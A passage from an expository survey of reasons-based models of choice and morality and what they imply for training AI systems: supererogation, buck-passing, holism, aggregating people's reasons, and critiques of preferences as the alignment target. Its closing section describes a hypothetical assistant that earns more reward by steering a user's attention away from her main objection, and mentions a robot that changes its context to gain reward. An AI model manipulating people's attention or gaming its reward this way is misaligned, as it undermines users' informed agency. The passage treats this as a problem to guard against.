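| café | rescue | 525 | 100 | yes |
| rescue | standing by | 100 | 0 | yes |
| rescue | café | 100 | 25 | yes |
| standing by | rescue | 500 | 100 | yes |
| standing by | café | 0 | 25 | no |

An option is permissible overall only if it is permissible against every alternative. The café and the rescue pass this test, but standing by does not. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and no requiring weight, so it can make not going in permissible but can never make going in wrong.

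A single weight can't express this. Suppose each option has one score and is permissible if no alternative scores higher. When the only options are the rescue and standing by, both are permissible, so they must have the same score. The same is true of the rescue and the café. But then standing by and the café must also have the same score, so standing by instead of keeping the promise would be permissible.

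The utilities that fitted this case earlier would make the rescue the worst option, and so forbid it. We could instead permit any option that scores within some margin of the best. That rule could fit all three comparisons, but it would make the rescue wrong if the burns were bad enough. On Tucker's account, the rescue stays permissible however bad the burns are.

The rescue is an example of *supererogation*, a good act that goes beyond what duty requires. In the doctoral thesis *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions*, Streit (2024) argues that distinguishing reasons that require an action from those that only justify it resolves many of the paradoxes about such acts.

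The learning systems described above don't make this distinction. In the graph with the cake, each reason has one weight, so the café and the rescue could both be permissible only if their totals were equal. The bridge robot derives an obligation from every reason, so none of its reasons merely permits an action.

Yu and colleagues assign their weights by hand. Choices alone would not be enough to learn them, because if someone goes to the café, we can't tell whether they thought the rescue was wrong or merely optional. A learner would need verdicts about which options are permissible in different sets of options. The cases that Alcaraz and colleagues use already include such verdicts.

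It would also have more weights to learn. In Yu and colleagues' example, a judge can award custody to the father, the mother or both. The grounds are that the child has a closer bond with the father, that there are better schools near the mother, and that the parents might cooperate. Each ground gets separate weights for each comparison, which makes 12 in total. If each ground kept the same two weights in every comparison, six would be enough. But in the burning building, the weight of avoiding the burns depends on the comparison.

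With the 12 weights, shared custody is impermissible, but awarding custody to either parent alone is permissible, so the judge still has to choose between the parents. Yu and colleagues suggest choosing whichever option is permissible by the larger margin. The father's justifying weight exceeds the mother's requiring weight by 7 − 2 = 5, while the mother's justifying weight exceeds the father's requiring weight by 6 − 3 = 3, so the father gets custody.

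### Who supplies the reasons?

| | What people supply | What the system learns | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcaraz and colleagues | the graph, and verdicts on cases | a weight for each consideration | 100 considerations in random graphs |
| Dargasz | the possible facts and obligations, and corrections with reasons | rules and their priorities | two rules on a 9 by 9 grid |
| Jahn and colleagues | the types of fact and action, some initial rules, and corrections with reasons | rules with variables, and their priorities | a worked example |
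| Yu and colleagues | the reasons and both kinds of weight | nothing | worked examples with up to three options |

The graph requires the most work in advance, because an expert has to identify every consideration and decide what it affects. After that, the system can learn from verdicts alone. The rule-based systems can begin with few rules or none, but each correction has to include a reason.

In all of these systems, people supply the list of candidate reasons. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that professional ethicists could describe the structure of cases in a well-understood field. In the bridge simulation, the judge can cite only facts that the simulation labels. If it doesn't record that the person on the bridge is a child, no correction can teach the robot that this matters. Methods such as Inverse Constitutional AI might help by suggesting candidate reasons for people to check.

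No person gave the verdicts or corrections in any of these tests. The verdicts for the genetic algorithm came from random graphs, and the judge on the bridge was a program whose verdicts were always consistent. So we don't know how many corrections a system would need from real people, or whether different people would teach it the same rules. One way to find out would be to have two groups separately correct the same therapy assistant, then compare the rules and priorities it learned from each.

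## Which reasons should a system learn, and is value or reason basic?

The judge on the bridge told the robot which reasons ought to count. A system that learns from ordinary choices can at best learn which reasons people act on, and some of those reasons are bad. Many people could defend the finance minister's tax on sugary drinks, but a system that learns from her choice should not conclude that her husband's profits are a reason for a tax.

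### Explaining a choice and justifying it

Dietrich and List explain a preference by the reasons that motivated the agent and the agent's weighing relation. For the preference to be justified, those reasons must also be the right normative reasons, or at least a permissible set of them, and the agent must weigh them acceptably. A preference that does not meet these conditions can still be *justifiable* if some acceptable combination of reasons and weights would have led to it. For example, the minister's tax is justifiable because of child obesity, even if obesity was not what motivated her.

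*A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) relates this work to an older divide between how people justify their actions, by citing reasons, and how outside observers describe those actions, in terms of beliefs and preferences. It argues that decision theory neglects reasons and so tends to devalue people's own understanding of what they do.

The policy maker in Dietrich and List's example supports invading an oil-producing country because the invasion promises cheap oil. That explains the preference, but they doubt that any mainstream theory of just war would accept cheap oil as a justification. They add that someone can have the right reasons and the wrong weighing relation, or the reverse. They give no example of the first case, so we construct one. Suppose that cheap oil ought to have a weight of 1 and war a weight of −5, and that investing in renewable energy scores 0.

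| Policy maker | Salient reasons | Weight of oil | Weight of war | Score of the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | oil | 1 | −5 | 1 |
| Dora | oil and war | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| someone with the right reasons and weights | oil and war | 1 | −5 | −4 |

Carl and Dora both support the invasion. Carl has ignored what the war would be like, and a vivid report might change his mind by making it salient to him. Dora has already thought about the war and doesn't mind it much. A learner could safely reuse the weights Carl gives to his reasons if it added the consideration he ignored, but from Dora it could reuse only her list of considerations. A learner that knew only their preferences could not tell whether to keep the weights or the list.

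What a system should learn also depends on its purpose. It needs Dora's actual weights to predict her vote, but to advise her it needs some view about what the weights should be, which it can't get from her choices alone.

### Moral theories as reasons structures

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) use their framework to describe what people ought to do. They treat a moral theory as a reasons structure that specifies what matters and how it matters, and the permissible options are those it selects. Under utilitarianism, for example, only total welfare matters, and more of it is better.

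They apply this to a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people but offers to spare nine if Jim, a passer-by, kills one.

| Theory | What matters | How it matters | What Jim should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimise deaths | the number of deaths | fewer is better | kill one person |
| do not kill | the number of deaths, and whether the chooser does the killing | anything that involves killing by the chooser ranks below anything that doesn't | refuse |

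These theories disagree about what Jim should do, but theories can also agree on which acts are right and disagree about why. Dietrich and List give the example of ethical egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own interests. We can say that Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses and Ben's when Ben chooses, or that the chooser's own welfare matters whoever is choosing. Both descriptions permit the same acts, but what matters changes with the person in the first and is always the same relational property in the second.

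Some philosophers, such as Jamie Dreier, think little is at stake in such cases. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who takes normative reasons seriously should reject this view, which they compare to the idea that a scientific theory only has to fit the observations.

A similar difference can affect how a learner acts. Suppose a system has watched only Ann, who always does what is best for herself. Both "Ann's welfare matters" and "the chooser's own welfare matters" fit everything it has seen. When the system makes its own choices, it would benefit Ann under the first rule and itself under the second.

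### Reasons first or value first?

A reasons structure specifies which considerations count, but not why. Philosophers disagree about whether things are good because we have reasons to favour them, or the other way round. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) introduces this area of philosophy to AI researchers.

Thomas Scanlon defended a reasons-first view in 1998. On his *buck-passing account*, to be good is to have other properties that give people reasons to respond in certain ways. If a resort is pleasant, its pleasantness is a reason to visit, but its being good is not a further reason. Someone who counted both would count the pleasantness twice. The account also explains how resorts, friendships and scientific discoveries can all be good without sharing one property that makes them good.

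The main difficulty is the *wrong-kind-of-reason problem*. In an example from Roger Crisp, a demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a saucer of mud. You have an excellent reason to prefer the mud, so the account seems to imply that the mud is good. A defender can say that the threat concerns the effects of preferring the mud, not the mud itself. But the defender then has to explain which reasons are of the right kind without relying on the idea of value.

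People who label data can have reasons of the wrong kind too. Suppose a company pays a bonus to anyone who picks the answer that most other raters pick. The bonus gives raters a reason unrelated to quality for picking the popular answer. A system that accurately learned all of a rater's reasons would learn this one as well.

On a value-first view, such as the one G. E. Moore held in 1903, the right act is the one that produces the most good. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella because being dry is better than being wet. The view explains why rain is a reason and why we can compare it with other reasons, since they all bear on how much good an act does. Sher's definition of a reason's weight as a difference in expected value fits this approach. The mud example is not a problem for this view, because a threat doesn't make the mud any better.

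Jim's case is a problem for value-first theories. If killing is bad, ten killings are worse than one, so it is hard to see how badness could give Jim a reason to refuse. A value-first theorist can say that a killing by Jim is especially bad from Jim's own point of view. Dreier and Douglas Portmore accept such theories as consequentialist. Dietrich and List object that if we keep admitting context-dependent properties, every theory might count as consequentialist.

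Knoks and Slavkovik also mention a view that starts from *fittingness*, or responding appropriately to a situation. On this view, something is valuable if it is fitting to value it, and threatening someone doesn't make it fitting for them to value mud. They compare two people who donate to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because most doctors have brown eyes. Only the first responds appropriately, even though both do the same thing.

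Finally, perhaps no single notion is basic. W. D. Ross held in 1930 that we can't define either rightness or goodness in other terms. The examples of the mud and Jim both support him, since each is a problem for one of the reductions. But a view like his doesn't explain why we so regularly have reasons to favour what is good.

| What is basic | What a system should ideally learn | Role of a single score |
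|---|---|---|
| reasons | which considerations count, and how much | a summary of the reasons |
| value | what is good, and which facts bear on it | the target itself, if it measures value |
| fittingness | which facts call for which responses | a partial record, because it omits what the agent was responding to |
| no single notion | judgements of several kinds | one target among several |

A designer doesn't have to settle this debate first. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that "because people are dying" is a good answer to why it is right to donate. If asked why that is a reason, a utilitarian would cite consequences and a Kantian would cite dignity, but both can accept the original answer. So a system could learn many reasons from people who disagree about where reasons come from. It would need the deeper explanation mainly in cases like Jim's, where the theories recommend different acts.

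### From reasons to a score and back

Even if reasons are basic, we might be able to turn them into a score, train a system on that score, and recover the reasons later. If weights are additive, we can calculate scores from weights and weights from scores. In the health-care example, universal and cheap care scored 3 and universal care that isn't cheap scored 2, so cheapness must have a weight of 1. To recover the weights, we only need to know the list of possible reasons and that all of them are salient.

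Under holism, we can still assign each bundle a score, but it is harder to work back from the scores to the reasons. For the dinner guest, red wine raises the score of a meal with meat and lowers that of a meal with fish, so it has no fixed weight. We can recover how the guest ranks the four bundles, but not how much each reason counts.

Composite properties, such as "fish and not red wine", would restore atomism, as Dietrich and List show for moral theories in general. But each option would then have exactly one property that matters, and that property's weight would explain no more than the old score did.

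Sometimes we can't compute a score from the reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a person who can stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate for a job in a country with material security but no political freedom. Suppose either choice seems permissible, and would still seem so if the job abroad paid slightly more. A score would have to rate staying as equal to emigrating at either salary, which would make the two salaries equally good, but the higher salary is clearly better.

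Dietrich and List give an abstract example with the same pattern. A reasons structure can produce this pattern if staying ties with each job, but the weighing relation is then not transitive. They also consider a more lenient rule that permits an option unless another available option strictly outweighs it. Under that rule, the weighing relation can leave staying and emigrating unranked.

A score also can't represent a genuine moral dilemma. Some theories forbid murder even when it is the only option, but among finitely many options, one always has the highest score.

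At other times a score is possible, but only if it takes the alternatives into account. Dietrich and List discuss a choice between curing one young person of a terminal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, and saving several billion from a very slight one. They assign these options a total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, respectively. Someone might choose to help the 10,000 over the one, and the billions over the 10,000, but the one over the billions. Because these preferences form a cycle, no fixed score for each option can represent them.

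To explain it, they add the property of being disrespectful. An option is disrespectful if someone loses far more under it than anyone would lose under some alternative. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when curing the dying person is also possible. If disrespectful options rank below all others, and welfare decides the rest, the weighing relation has no cycles. A score based on both disrespect and welfare can then reproduce the choices.

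### What one number leaves out

In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue that training on rewards "flattens" reasons. A single trained function records how strongly considerations count, but not which one overrides another, or why.

For example, a promise might add 2 to the score of an act, and the score might fall back to 0 if the other person releases you from it. The score is 0 whether the release cancels the promise or is a separate reason with a weight of −2. But if the next promise is more solemn and has a weight of 5, a release that cancels it leaves 0, while a release that counts as −2 leaves 3. So we can't work out the score for the second promise from the scores for the first, even if those were right.

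Baum and colleagues accept that something inside a network might track a norm as a by-product of training. So their argument shows that rewards don't guarantee that a system learns how reasons relate, but it doesn't rule out the system learning this.

Knoks and Slavkovik also see problems with treating a reward as a reason. Smoking a cigarette is good for you because it gives you pleasure and bad for you because it harms your health, but a reward function gives the act one number. Reasons also seem to come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, that we can't always add up. Knoks and Slavkovik consider a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that has a separate reward for each value and ranks the values in a fixed order of priority. This is closer to a list of reasons, but the order can't change with the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet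 a friend for dinner, but in another situation a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

They favour methods that can explain an overall verdict by the reasons for and against it. They think machine ethics has mostly overlooked this part of philosophy, and they list Faroldi's *Reasons-based artificial agents* (2026) and the work of Alcaraz and colleagues among the exceptions.

### The case against preferences as the target

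*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues more broadly against treating preferences as basic. One of its central arguments is that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A system that learns only the preferences is unlikely to extend them to new options in ways people would endorse.

The paper proposes modeling a decision in three stages. A person *evaluates* the options by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, *commensurates* the results where possible, and then *decides*. This resembles a reasons structure, except that how people trade off their values can change with the context. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Dietrich and List show that almost any moral theory with changing weights has a counterpart with fixed weights and the same verdicts.

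The paper also argues that expected utility theory covers how to satisfy preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable. It therefore suggests aligning a system with the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people affected agree on these standards. For example, if a patient with a cold wanted antibiotics, a system that matched preferences would prescribe them, while one that followed the standards of a good doctor would explain why they won't help.

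*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also objects that current methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Position* (2026) argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, so representing everyone's preferences more fairly would not be enough.

One reply in defense of preferences is that the patient would not want antibiotics if they knew more, so the system should satisfy informed preferences. *Beyond Preferences* accepts this as a partial solution. It works when a preference rests on ignorance, but when someone's values themselves change, the later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones.

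Another reply is to keep a utility function and make honesty and helpfulness its inputs. The paper objects that this assumes people can always trade their values off against each other. It also objects that judging whether an act is helpful involves working out what someone is trying to do. The first objection seems right in the case of the emigrant. The second is weaker, because a language model can often work that out, and a utility function can use the model's judgement as an input.

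A defender can also ask how people would agree on the standards for a good assistant without saying which standards they prefer. Preferences would then still matter, but they would be about how assistants should behave in general, not about individual replies. The paper itself accepts single scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost.

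### Where people disagree

When two people still disagree after sharing all their information, standard theory can only combine their preferences into a compromise. Dietrich and List suggest asking first whether the two people are moved by different reasons or weigh the same reasons differently. If only their reasons differ, they can discuss which considerations are relevant, and agreeing on these would end the dispute. Differences in weight are harder to resolve, since it is an open question whether deliberation can change a person's weighing relation.

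They also propose combining people's reasons and weights instead of their preferences, but don't work out a method. Here is a simple one, applied to three residents voting on a new road. Each resident supports the road if their score for it is above 0. The residents agree on the weights but consider different reasons.

| | Shorter journeys | Fewer accidents | Loss of a wood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
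| Ann | 2 | – | −3 | −1 |
| Ben | – | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Cal | 2 | 2 | – | 4 |
| Reasons that at least two residents count | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

The residents reject the road by two votes to one. But each of the three reasons matters to a majority of them, and together the reasons favour the road. If discussion made all three reasons salient to everyone, the residents would support the road unanimously. The total of their scores would also favour the road, but it would not show that they disagree only because each has left out one of the reasons.

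One weakness of the method is that its result depends on how we divide up the reasons. If Ann cared about the trees in the wood and Ben about the birds, neither reason would have a majority, and the total would rise to 4, even though they object to much the same thing. The method also ignores why someone leaves a reason out. Cal may have forgotten the wood, or may have decided after careful thought that it doesn't matter.

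### Changing what people notice

A system can help people by drawing their attention to a reason they have neglected, but it can also steer their attention to get approval. Suppose an assistant recommends the road to Ann and earns a reward equal to her score for it, which is currently −1. If the assistant tells her about the accidents, her score rises to 1. If it instead keeps her mind off the wood, her score rises to 2. If it does both, her score rises to 4. The assistant earns the most when Ann forgets her main objection, and it can achieve this without lying to her or changing her weights.

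*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that the goal of satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want. A reasons structure at least separates the two ways of influencing Ann, because one adds a reason and the other removes one.

Making the reward depend on the context doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant could still gain by changing the context, as Nadia's robot could by pouring away the coffee. *Beyond Preferences* suggests building systems that rank outcomes only within the same sequence of contexts and have no preference between different sequences. Such an assistant would look for the best plan given what Ann notices, without trying to change what she notices. But it would also have no reason to remind her of the wood. The paper adds that it is unclear how to build such systems at scale.

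A simpler safeguard would be to show Ann all the considerations and ask her again. Her score for this road would fall from 4 to 1. Her score for a road that prevented no accidents would fall from 2 to −1, which would show that her support had depended on the distraction. But the list would influence what she notices, as writing down reasons did for the students who then rated jams, so someone would still have to decide which considerations belong on it.
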